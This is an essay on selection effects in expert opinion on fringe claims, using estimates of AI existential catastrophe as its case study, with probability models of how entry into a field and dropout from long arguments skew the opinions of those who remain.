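# Selection effects in expert opinion on fringe claims, and whose estimates of AI catastrophe to use

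## Whose opinion counts when a claim is on the fringe

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity, or permanently end its control over its own future, differ several-fold between groups of informed people. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% among 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on such risks. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median in its 2023 survey of AI researchers at large was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Superforecasters, people chosen for their top accuracy in past tournaments on short-range questions, gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100 in a 2022 tournament, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

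Each side has a reason to think the other asked the wrong people. Anyone who goes to a summit on existential risk has probably already decided that the risk is real, and the summit survey's own write-up includes this warning. The usual reply is that most AI researchers have hardly studied the question. Only about 10% of those in the 2023 survey said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve much sooner than this one. Surveys also miss people who decline to answer. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions but didn't answer them because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

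These complaints could all be right at once. If so, no group's figure can be taken as "what the experts think", and a reader has to work out what each figure is evidence of.

### What "fringe" means, and whether AI catastrophe still fits

Here, a fringe claim is a scientific or technological claim that most qualified people reject or ignore at a given time. Continental drift was a fringe claim in 1930 and ordinary geology by 1970. Calling a claim fringe describes how qualified people regard it at the time and leaves open whether it is true.

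A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters which people or cases one observes. For example, a poll of a restaurant's regulars about its quality has a selection effect, because people who dislike the restaurant tend not to become regulars.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Surveys word it differently, and respondents interpret the same wording differently. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of "permanent human disempowerment", which the question grouped with extinction. The press uses the shorthand "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation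 or a loss of control over society.

Whether AI catastrophe is still a fringe claim in 2026 depends on the version of the claim. Most AI researchers reject the strong version, that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe, and their median estimate of the chance is 5% or 10%. The weak version, that the chance is at least several percent, is hard to call fringe, since half of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or more. They may still ignore the risk in practice. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues take as a sign that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. But the question measures priority, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe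 at 10% this century can still worry most about misinformation this year, so the two surveys do not contradict each other.

Outside the field, the claim's standing has fluctuated. At the 2025 summit in Paris, policymakers moved away from existential risks and tended to dismiss them as speculative, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. By September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had drawn over 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, the head of the company's Alignment Science team, as putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making advanced AI systems act as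 intended) and had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The same month, a majority of the national security experts in a survey put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, supported the survey.

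This kind of attention is a poor guide to what most qualified people think, and Hubinger and Christiano belong to the group whose selection is in dispute. It's probable that the strong version is still fringe and the weak version no longer is. But when judging alignment researchers, how fringe the claim used to be matters as much as how fringe it is now. Many senior people joined the field when few others took even the weak version seriously, so any selection effect acted on them then.

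### One case, many classes

Choosing a group to ask is a special case of the reference class problem in probability theory. Any person or event belongs to many classes. The outcome of interest happens at different rates in those classes, and no fact about the case settles which rate is right. The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it.

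Life tables show it well. Woloshin, Landsman and colleagues (2023), in *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status*, calculated Americans' chances of dying within ten years. Take a Black woman of 60 who smokes:

| What one knows about her, besides sex and race | Chance of death within ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Her age | 13.1% |
| That she smokes | anywhere from 1.6% (at 30) to 44.4% (at 70) |
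| Her age and that she smokes | 25.6% |

If she had never smoked, the last figure would be 9.6%. The 13.1% is still the correct rate for a class she belongs to, and an insurer who knew only her age would be right to use it.

The natural response is to use the narrowest class available. Reichenbach recommended roughly this, but only among classes with reliable statistics. This works for the smoker, but if we keep narrowing the class by adding her town, her job and the age at which her grandmother died, it soon contains only her and no deaths to count. Venn saw that people stop narrowing for this practical reason, when losing more people from the class would outweigh the closer resemblance of those who remain.

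Venn also described a harder case, in which neither class contains the other. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and that nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite predictions for a consumptive Englishman. He needs a record of how consumptive Englishmen fare in Madeira, and he has none. Venn thought that a sensible person would go by the disease and disregard the nationality, but he was clear that this choice relies on outside knowledge about what causes illness, because the frequencies alone don't settle the question.

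In a 2007 paper, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, not only those who define it as a frequency. If a believer's theory permits any number that is consistent with her other numbers, it doesn't help her choose one. If she adds a rule that ties her beliefs to the record, she has to say which record. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind. A person then has one chance of death given her age and another given her age and her smoking, and the two don't conflict because there is no single unconditional chance of death that both are meant to measure. I think this dissolves the paradox, but it doesn't tell anyone which condition to act on.

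*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. A life insurer makes many such predictions, while anyone asking about AI catastrophe has one case and no completed examples.

### A class of judges and a class of claims

This subject involves choosing two kinds of reference class, and people often shift between them when they argue. A reference class of judges is the group of people whose average opinion we use as evidence about a claim, such as alignment researchers or everyone who publishes on machine learning. A reference class of claims is the set of past claims or events whose success rate we use as a starting probability. Someone can be sure that AI researchers are the right people to ask and still not know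 which past predictions resemble theirs.

A thread on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, shows the second kind of dispute. taw's *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* put belief in a coming technological upheaval in the class of beliefs in the arrival of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a "consistent 0% success rate". It treated cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, the same way, on the grounds that everything that ever promised eternal life has failed. Other users proposed different classes. One suggested techniques for recovering from what doctors once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and CPR, but conceded that his examples all concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Another reply called the exercise "Reference Class Tennis".

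The best objection in the thread came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Before the Wright brothers, powered flight and perpetual motion both had a record of failed attempts. He argued that people could have told the two apart without hindsight. He was right, because birds fly and physics gives independent reasons for thinking perpetual motion impossible. As in Venn's point about the lungs, telling the cases apart takes knowledge of how things work, which a count of past failures doesn't provide. But, as another user replied, it is easy to construct a good-sounding argument for almost anything, and a non-expert often can't see what is wrong with it.

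Selection can distort either kind of class. With judges, it does so by shifting the average, as the life tables show. If half of a clinic's Black women patients aged 60 smoke and the other half have never smoked, we would expect about 17.6% of them to die within ten years, compared with 13.1% in the population. No woman's risk has changed, but the clinic's average is higher because of which women go there.

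Opinions behave in the same way. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development went ahead unimpeded. The median answer was 50% before the talk and 70% afterwards. The talk may explain the 20-point rise, but it can't explain the initial 50%, because nobody had heard it yet. Much of that initial figure probably reflects who chose to attend, though the "unimpeded" condition raises it as well. The comparison covers only the 89 people who answered both times, so it excludes anyone who left early.

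Memory often determines which claims get counted. In the same LessWrong thread, taw said that nobody had really predicted the fall of the Soviet Union. A user with friends in the intelligence services objected that everyone he knew there in the late 1980s had given it ten years at most. When asked for documentation, he checked and found plenty of stories about casual office talk, but only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them more or less after the fact. He also learned that policy analysts who could quote their old papers as predicting the collapse had elsewhere predicted that the Soviet Union would overtake the West. A success rate based on such recollections would be misleadingly high.

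Predictions of human extinction are subject to a more unusual selection effect. Anyone counting how many have come true must be alive, so the count is always zero, however dangerous the world is.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a claim by dividing the observation's probability if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that a specialist believes it. Suppose also that specialists who came to the question with an open mind end up believing such claims 60% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

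Suppose instead that the specialist joined the field because she already believed the claim, and that people like her believe it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 1.125, and the reader's 10% rises to about 11%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. She may know far more than the open-minded specialist, and her arguments could still be strong evidence for the claim, but her belief alone is very weak evidence.

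Log-odds put such changes on a scale where they add up. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 50% is zero and smaller probabilities are negative. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.1 to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability. The summit's 25% becomes −1.10, the AI researchers' 5% becomes −2.94 and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes −5.57. The summit looks like the outlier in percentage points, at 20 points above the researchers, who are less than 5 above the superforecasters. In log-odds, however, the researchers are further from the superforecasters (2.6) than from the summit (1.8). The comparison is rough, since the superforecasters' question covered only extinction and the other two also counted disempowerment. A reader who takes the figures at face value and starts from the superforecasters' estimate needs evidence with a likelihood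 ratio of about 14 to reach the AI researchers' estimate, then further evidence with a ratio of about 6 to reach the summit's.

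## How joining a field filters its members' opinions

When people join a field because they already find its claim plausible, their average estimate tends to be higher than that of equally informed people who never joined. A simple model gives a sense of how much higher and helps show which facts about such a field are evidence about the claim.

### A threshold for joining

Suppose that, among everyone who knows enough about a claim to have an opinion on it, estimates of its probability follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) when written in log-odds. Its centre μ is the log-odds of the population's median estimate, and its standard deviation σ measures how much people disagree. People join the field if and only if their log-odds exceed a threshold t. In this first version of the model, members learn nothing by joining and never change their minds.

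The share of people who join is then

share = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The members' opinions are the part of the bell curve to the right of t, which statisticians call a truncated normal distribution. Half of the members lie above the members' median, so the fraction of the whole population above that point is half of the share who joined. This gives

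members' median = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − share/2)

where Φ⁻¹ runs Φ backwards, from a fraction to the point that has this fraction below it. The result is in log-odds, and 1/(1 + e^(−L)) turns log-odds of L back into a probability.

Suppose that the population's median estimate is 3%, the spread is 1.5 in log-odds, and people join if they give the claim a probability above 10%. With this spread, about two thirds of people give estimates between 0.7% and 12%. In log-odds, the median is −3.48 and the threshold is −2.20, so the threshold is 1.28/1.5, or 0.85, standard deviations above the median. About 20% of people are above the threshold and join. Half of them, or about 10% of the population, are above the members' median. The members' median is therefore 1.29 standard deviations above the population's, at −3.48 + 1.5 × 1.29 = −1.54, which is a probability of about 18%.

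If the population's median is instead 0.3%, a tenth as high, the threshold is 2.41 standard deviations above it and only 0.8% of people join. The median among those who join is 2.65 standard deviations above the population's, at log-odds of −1.83, which is still about 14%.

| Population's median | Share who join | Members' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 23% |
| 3% | 19.7% | 18% |
| 0.3% | 0.81% | 14% |
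| 0.03% | 0.004% | 12% |

Between the second row and the last, the population's median falls a hundredfold and the share who join falls almost 5,000-fold, while the members' median falls from 18% to 12%. The members' median can't go below 10%, because nobody below 10% joins. A bell curve drops so steeply in its tail that most people above a distant threshold are only just above it.

The threshold and the spread have more effect. With a population median of 3%, lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% brings the members' median down from 18% to 11%, and widening the spread from 1.5 to 2.5 takes it up to 29%. So in this model the members' median mostly reflects how convinced people have to be before they join, and how widely people disagree. (The numbers are invented, but philosophy of religion, parapsychology and cold fusion provide measured cases.)

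The filter also skews opinion among people who don't join, though usually less. When the population's median is 3%, the median of those who don't join is 2.1%, because removing the fifth who do join doesn't shift the rest very far. The distortion is larger when about half the population joins. In the first row of the table, members have a median of 23% and non-members a median of 4%, even though both groups have the same information.

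### What the members' agreement is worth

A group's agreement, like a single specialist's belief, is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. With a sharp threshold of 10%, every member gives the claim a probability above 10% whether or not it is true, so learning that a particular member does so has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

The share of informed people who join can be much better evidence than the members' median estimate. Suppose the median estimate among all informed people would be 3% if the claim were true and 0.3% if it were false. A randomly chosen informed person would then be about 24 times as likely to join if the claim were true. The members' median would also differ, at 18% if the claim were true and 14% if it were false, but this difference is very hard to use because nobody knows the threshold for joining precisely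 enough. If the threshold were 7% instead of 10%, a population with a median of 3% would also produce members with a median of 14%.

The share of informed people who join a field is hard to measure, because that requires counting those who could have joined and didn't. The size of the field is a poor substitute, since it also depends on salaries and on how many people have heard of the claim.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman reached the same principle from a different problem in *Experts* (2001). He asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many other experts take each side. His main counterexample to counting is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with the guru add no evidence beyond his own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is.

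Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Call the claim H and the experts X and Y. If a novice already knows that X believes H, then learning that Y believes it too multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the novice's opinion should not change at all. The factor is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's belief is additional evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might have done a separate experiment, or have heard X's reasons and looked for flaws in them that X had missed.

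Goldman's argument applies to the threshold model even though its members don't follow one another and could all have reached their opinions alone. *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, explains why with the example of a chicken whose sex is in question. Millions of people judge by its strut and say it is male, while one woman judges by its head movements and says it is female. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions may never have met, but once one of them has spoken we know what the others will say, so all of them together count as one opinion against hers. Barnett holds that an opinion is redundant when we could have predicted it from what we already knew. An entry filter makes members' opinions predictable, because anyone who knows the threshold and knows that a person joined already knows that she gives the claim a probability above 10%. Only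 her exact figure adds information, and the table shows how little such figures depend on the population's opinion.

Two philosophers have argued that dependent opinions count for more than this. David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. His central point is about what he calls meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who is an expert. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, summarises the point with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust in her is a reason to trust her.

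This is right, and an example gives a rough sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be sound, and right 90% of the time, or a guesser, and right half the time. Her prediction of rain has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If a follower repeats what sound forecasters say 80% of the time and what guessers say 40% of the time, his repeating her prediction raises the ratio to 3.3. More followers like him can never raise it above 9, the ratio for a forecaster known to be sound, because they vouch only for her competence. I also think the case fits Goldman's condition better than it refutes it. For a listener who is unsure about the forecaster, the follower is more likely to repeat her when she is right, since sound forecasters are right more often and he favours them.

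Some people join a field because they trust its founder. Their trust is evidence about the founder if they would have rejected a worse one, and it's better evidence if we know how many people listened to the founder and decided not to join.

Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 by distinguishing two ways of relying on someone else. A student who copies a neighbour's answer might do it blindly, or she might check that the neighbour is reliable, watch for signs of error and compare the answer with what she already knows. Lackey calls the second kind of reliance autonomous and thinks it gives the copied answer extra support. In her view, someone who copies blindly is too irrational to count as an expert, so examples of blind copying can't show that dependent experts add no support.

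Barnett accepts much of this but asks whether the checking could have changed the answer. Suppose the neighbour is right five times in six, and the copier catches half of the neighbour's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. Their agreement then raises the probability that the answer is right from 83% to 91%. If the copier checks every answer but never changes any, we could have predicted the agreement, so it adds no evidence. The same question seems right to ask about a field. If a member has read every objection and still believes, her belief adds little evidence unless a good objection would have changed her mind.

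Coady applies a similar idea to rumours. People tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so a rumour that has spread widely has passed many people's judgement. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's 2012 book *What to Believe Now*, objects that people judge plausibility by what they already believe. In medieval Europe the blood libel, the story that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals, spread easily among people who already hated Jews, so its spread was no reason to believe it. Research on workplace rumours, which Alexandra also cites, found that they tend to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulate. But at work the listeners have a stake in the truth, some of them are in a position to know it, and everyone remembers who was wrong last time. Members of a field whose central claim nobody can check for decades may have a stake in the truth, but the field mostly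 lacks people in a position to know it and a record of who has been wrong. If its recruits also come from one subculture with shared assumptions, their separate judgements that the claim is plausible could count for little more than one.

### Looser thresholds and other reasons to join

The sharp threshold is the least realistic part of the model, and the result depends heavily on it. Some people would work on a catastrophe they considered 2% likely because the stakes are so high, while others would want better than even odds before they gave up another career. We can instead give each person their own threshold, unrelated to what they believe, with the thresholds centred on 10% as before and a spread of 1.5 in log-odds. About two thirds of the thresholds then fall between 2.4% and 33%.

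Another version keeps the sharp threshold but adds people who join for the salary or out of curiosity. In the last row of the table below, 1% of those under the threshold join anyway. Each cell gives the members' median, with the share who join in brackets.

| Who joins | Population's median is 3% | Population's median is 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone above 10% | 18% (19.7%) | 14% (0.81%) |
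| Everyone above their own threshold | 10% (27%) | 2.7% (4.4%) |
| Everyone above 10%, and 1% of the rest | 17% (20.5%) | 2.0% (1.8%) |

With personal thresholds, the members' median rises and falls with the population's. It is too high by a factor of three in one case and nine in the other, but a reader could tell the two populations apart by surveying members alone. The 1% who join anyway make almost no difference when the claim is fairly popular, because believers outnumber them about 25 to 1. When hardly anyone believes the claim, those who join anyway make up more than half of the field and bring its median down to 2%.

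This weakens the case for dismissing a field's opinion merely because its members chose to join it. How much weight their opinion deserves depends on how strongly people's existing beliefs determine whether they join, which probably changes as a field ages. Joining a field with no money or prestige takes conviction, but once it offers good salaries and interesting problems, people with ordinary opinions also have reasons to apply. Employers can undo this effect if they prefer applicants who already believe in the mission.

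People who join for pay pose a different problem, since they may come to hold the opinion that keeps them paid. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may not be bias, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising, which would be another selection effect. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Members might habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding, and a novice who asked a second member for confirmation would hear the same overstatement.

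### Members who leave and members who conform

The example so far assumes that nobody leaves the field. Suppose again that the threshold is sharp and the population median is 3%, and that new evidence halves everyone's odds on the claim. If all the members stayed, their median would fall from 18% to about 10%. But if those who drop below 10% leave, the field loses just over half its members, and the median of those who remain is 16%. Surveys of members before and after would show a fall of less than two points. Readers could easily conclude that the evidence had barely changed members' opinions, because the second survey would miss the people who left, whose opinions account for most of the change.

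Leaving a job is harder than not applying for it, so people probably stay on at levels of doubt that would have kept them from joining. These doubters lower the field's median estimate towards the population's, provided they answer surveys honestly. If their colleagues treat them badly, they will leave or at least stop answering honestly.

Members may also come to agree with their colleagues. If everyone moves halfway towards the members' median in log-odds, the median stays at 18% and the spread halves. The field looks more united, although nobody has learned anything about the claim. If they instead move halfway towards a respected founder who gives the claim 50%, the median rises from 18% to 32%. It isn't safe to assume that colleagues are independent just because there is no evidence that they have copied each other. When the philosopher John Pollock suggested roughly that default, Goldman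 replied that two people in the same area have very often been influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

Philosophers disagree about how much damage this does. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they have judged autonomously. In his sense, an expert loses autonomy when she accepts a claim on a colleague's word, but not when she assesses the colleague's evidence or argument herself.

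Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a gap in Dellsén's proof. The proof compares a more independent group with a less independent one and assumes that both are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. But if the individual experts are equally inclined to accept the claim, the less independent group agrees more often across true and false claims together. The assumption therefore implies that all of that group's extra agreement is on false claims. If we assume instead that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses and the less independent group becomes the better guide.

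Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because experts with different knowledge who think for themselves can raise more objections to a claim, and a claim that survives more objections is less likely to be wrong. I find this more convincing than the formal proof, and it means that a rise in agreement after people join a field is ambiguous. Members may agree more because they have taken a colleague's word, like Goldman's followers, or because they have persuaded each other with arguments, in which case they may have become more reliable.

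### Telling selection from learning

A field's members usually attribute their high estimates to learning instead, since they have studied the question and other people haven't. Selection and learning can produce the same median in a single survey, but they predict different things about how individual members' views change over time and about members who arrived by unusual routes.

Surveying recruits when they join a field helps show whether its members' opinions formed before or after entry. Suppose the field's median estimate is 18%. If new recruits already have a median of 17% on their first day, working in the field has barely changed their estimates. If their median is 5%, the difference arose after they joined. Kestin and Soares took this kind of measurement on a small scale with their Harvard audience. Asking recruits is better than asking members what they used to think, because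 people misremember their old opinions. But many people read the arguments for years before they join, so a high estimate on the first day might reflect careful study. Ideally, the first measurement would come before a person's first serious contact with the claim. Even that would miss people who give up partway through a chain of arguments before anyone surveys them.

If members' opinions respond to evidence, some members should become less convinced as they work, at least for a while. A field in which some people have moved from 30% to 5% and others from 5% to 30% shows that its work can count against the claim. Barnett asks for this kind of evidence in his question about double-checking. If everyone moves up, the evidence may be strong, but we would see the same pattern if the people who moved down had left, so any count of these changes has to include former members. Steady upward movement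 over many years is more suspicious than a single jump, because people who can foresee that their estimate will rise should raise it now.

Members who joined for unrelated reasons, such as an engineer who took the job for the salary or a statistician whom a government department assigned to the topic, did not pass through the same filter. If they start with the population's opinion and end up with the field's, selection can't explain the change. If their estimate is still 3% after five years of the same work, selection probably explains most of the gap between the field and everyone else. There may be few such members, and some will have chosen this employer over another because the claim already interested them, so a small difference between them and other members wouldn't mean much.

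None of these observations separates learning from conformity, because a newcomer surrounded by believers may drift towards their view without hearing a good argument. Comparing people who studied the same evidence in different places and had little contact would help. Another approach follows from Dellsén's example of a doctor who gives a second opinion. She may report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if her overall belief gives weight to the first doctor's diagnosis. A survey could ask members for two estimates, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that also gives weight to their colleagues' views. If the two are far apart, much of the field's agreement comes from members' trust in each other. People probably can't fully set aside what their colleagues think, so the gap would probably understate the effect.

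Suppose a population's median estimate is 3%, with a spread of 1.5. If only the most convinced 1% joined a field, the members' median would be about 60%. If a field of that size has a median of 20% instead, people may disagree less than the example assumes, since a spread of 0.8 would give about 20%. A survey of the wider population could check this. If the spread is 1.5, the field must contain many people who joined for reasons other than belief or who have changed their minds since.

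## Long arguments and the readers who drop out

A long argument filters its audience repeatedly, because readers can stop at any step they find unconvincing. This happens earlier than the entry filter, which acts once, when someone decides whether to join a field. The economist Philip Trammell described the result of this repeated filtering in a 2019 essay. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted the essay's central passage on LessWrong under the same title, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

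Trammell's examples of uncommon beliefs were that Sikhism is true and that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. Someone who meets such a claim hears a first round of arguments and gives up if they don't impress her. Otherwise she raises her remaining objections, a believer answers with a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well accept the claim. Believers can then correctly say that the doubters have never engaged with the arguments, but this would be equally true if the claim were false.

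### An argument with five steps

Suppose an argument has five steps, and 60% of the people who reach each step find it convincing enough to go on, whether or not it is sound. Of 1,000 people who start, 600 get past the first step, 360 the second, 216 the third, 130 the fourth and 78, or about 8%, the fifth. All 78 accept the conclusion, because anyone who rejected a step stopped reading. A survey of people who got through all five steps would find unanimous agreement even if the third step were wrong.

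The 922 people who stopped objected to different steps, 400 to the first, 240 to the second, 144 to the third, 86 to the fourth and 52 to the fifth. At each step, 60% of the people who considered it accepted it, including everyone who finished. A believer who asks doubters one by one for their reasons will therefore find each time that most people who considered that step disagree with the doubter, even though 92% of readers rejected the argument. Trammell found this more disturbing than the agreement among finishers, and it's why having an answer to every objection feels like stronger evidence than it is.

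This can happen even if no reader is gullible. Trammell describes an argument's apparent strength to a reader as its true strength plus a random error that averages zero across readers. If the errors follow a bell curve and 60% of readers go on, those who go on have overrated the step by an average of 0.64 standard deviations of the error.

If some readers are also easier to convince than others, the later steps will look better than they are. If half of the readers accept any given step 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the first step keeps 60% of readers, the second keeps 75% of those remaining, the third 84% and the fifth 89%. The steps are equally good, but the rate rises because most of the readers who are harder to convince leave early. In a comment that Noosphere89 quotes, a user called 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible opening drives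 away anyone who would have caused trouble later. A belief system with a bad first step will attract fewer refutations of its other steps, whether or not anyone planned this.

Whether a reader was right to stop depends on how the argument works. If the conclusion needs every step, someone who rejects the second has no reason to read the third. But if the later steps are replies to objections, she may leave just before the reply that would have changed her mind. The case for AI catastrophe is a mixture of the two. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets it out in numbered stages. One stage is that the future will very likely be bad if most goal-directed superhuman AI systems have bad goals. This stage needs only one of several supports, such as the rapid destruction of humanity. A reader who finds a sudden takeover absurd might stop there without considering a slow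 loss of control, which would support the stage just as well.

Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, pointed out that people may sample the whole case and lose patience with all of it at once, rather than take the arguments in order. Steiner thought this would make little difference to the result, which seems right. But it would make the filter harder to measure, because there would be no step at which to count people leaving.

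### When finishing is evidence

Trammell didn't make the harsh assumption that unsound steps keep as many readers as sound ones. If every step in the example were stronger by one standard deviation of the readers' error, 57% of readers would finish instead of 8%, and if every step were weaker by the same amount, fewer than one in 1,000 would. Like the share of informed people who join a field, the share of readers who finish can be much better evidence than the finishers' opinions.

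A single unsound step is enough to invalidate an argument, but it can be hard to detect from how many readers finish. Suppose that each sound step keeps 70% of the readers who reach it and each unsound step keeps 50%. Then 16.8% of readers finish an argument with five sound steps, and 12.0% finish one with four sound steps and one unsound step. Learning that one randomly chosen reader finished favors the sound argument by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Counting the finishers among 1,000 readers would easily distinguish the two cases, but only for someone who already knew the 70% and 50% rates. Arguments also lose readers by being long, technical or dull. Knowing where readers stop would help more. If four steps each keep 70% of readers and one keeps 50%, that one deserves a closer look.

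It would be useful to know how many people start the argument, how many leave at each step and why, and how these numbers compare with those for other long arguments that later proved right or wrong. Probably no one has this data for AI risk.

People who have to read to the end are a simpler source of evidence. A referee, a student on a compulsory course or a hired critic will finish an argument they would otherwise have dropped. If 50 such people read the five-step argument and judged each step as other readers do, about four would accept the conclusion. If 30 accepted it, the later steps would have to be resolving doubts that the earlier ones left open. Trammell expected that most people picked at random and made to hear everything would remain unpersuaded. The filter alone doesn't guarantee this result, so an experiment could refute the prediction.

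Believers sometimes cite the poor quality of the criticism instead. Over about four years, the LessWrong user Raemon became convinced that AI risk was serious, partly by reading critics who didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as some evidence but thought that the filter limits how much anyone can learn from it. The filter would also produce poor criticism, because people who drop out after the first step will write about that step. Critics who have read everything and still disagree are more informative. Raemon has since met some who addressed most of the real points, and remains convinced that AI is extremely risky.

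Trammell's later essay *Ingroup deference* makes a sharper objection to "they haven't engaged". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, puts the risk from AI much lower than Yudkowsky does, and he has studied it much less. But if Zuckerberg thought Yudkowsky was simply better informed, he could adopt Yudkowsky's estimate without reading a single argument, as people do with weather forecasts. The essay relies on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people can't openly hold different estimates of the same event if they start from the same probabilities, update them rationally, and have common knowledge of both facts (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on). A lasting public disagreement therefore can't come from a difference in information alone. Zuckerberg must doubt Yudkowsky's starting assumptions or his reasoning, and that doubt is evidence too, though it may be weak if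 he formed it casually.

The essay then partly defends the complaint. Suppose that half of a population starts by giving a claim a probability of 1/3 and the other half 1/2. A researcher investigates, with a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies raising an estimate by 1/6, a 10% chance of finding evidence that justifies lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of finding nothing. She announces that her estimate is 1/2. She may have started at 1/3 and learned something, or started at 1/2 and learned nothing. The second explanation is eight times as likely, so an outsider should raise his own estimate by only 1/54. A friend who knows she started at 1/3 should raise his by the full 1/6, and one who knows she started at 1/2 shouldn't change his at all.

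This gives people who have watched a community's beliefs develop a reason to trust it more, or less, than outsiders do. But they need to know something outsiders don't, and the essay questions whether they do in the case of AI-driven economic growth. Investors have strong incentives to find out why some people expect growth to explode, and the reasons are not well hidden.

### Which arguments people find

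People who drop out of an argument seldom write the case against it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that this distorts which arguments get made, as well as the opinions of those who read them. A small and intelligent community has spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into the opposite case. Someone who first hears the case and thinks the chance of catastrophe can't be more than one in a million will usually work on something else.

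Sempere quotes fellow forecasters who compare the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so defenders have a ready answer to each common objection, and most objectors haven't heard it. One forecaster added that defenders of evolution have a similar archive of answers to creationists, so having one doesn't make a view wrong. Sempere himself put the chance of doom at around 10% and was mainly objecting to estimates like 80% by 2070.

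Hanson (2022), in *Argument Selection Bias*, writes that people commonly decide what to believe by adding up all the arguments they know on each side, weighting each by its internal strength. Sempere's point is a problem for this method, because if one side has had ten times as many people looking for arguments, a reader can weigh every argument correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in the comments that the effect was real but minor. People have argued about the question for decades, he wrote, and a tenfold difference in effort matters much less in finding the thousandth argument than the tenth. Sempere answered that Bensinger had a job in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say that MIRI was wrong.

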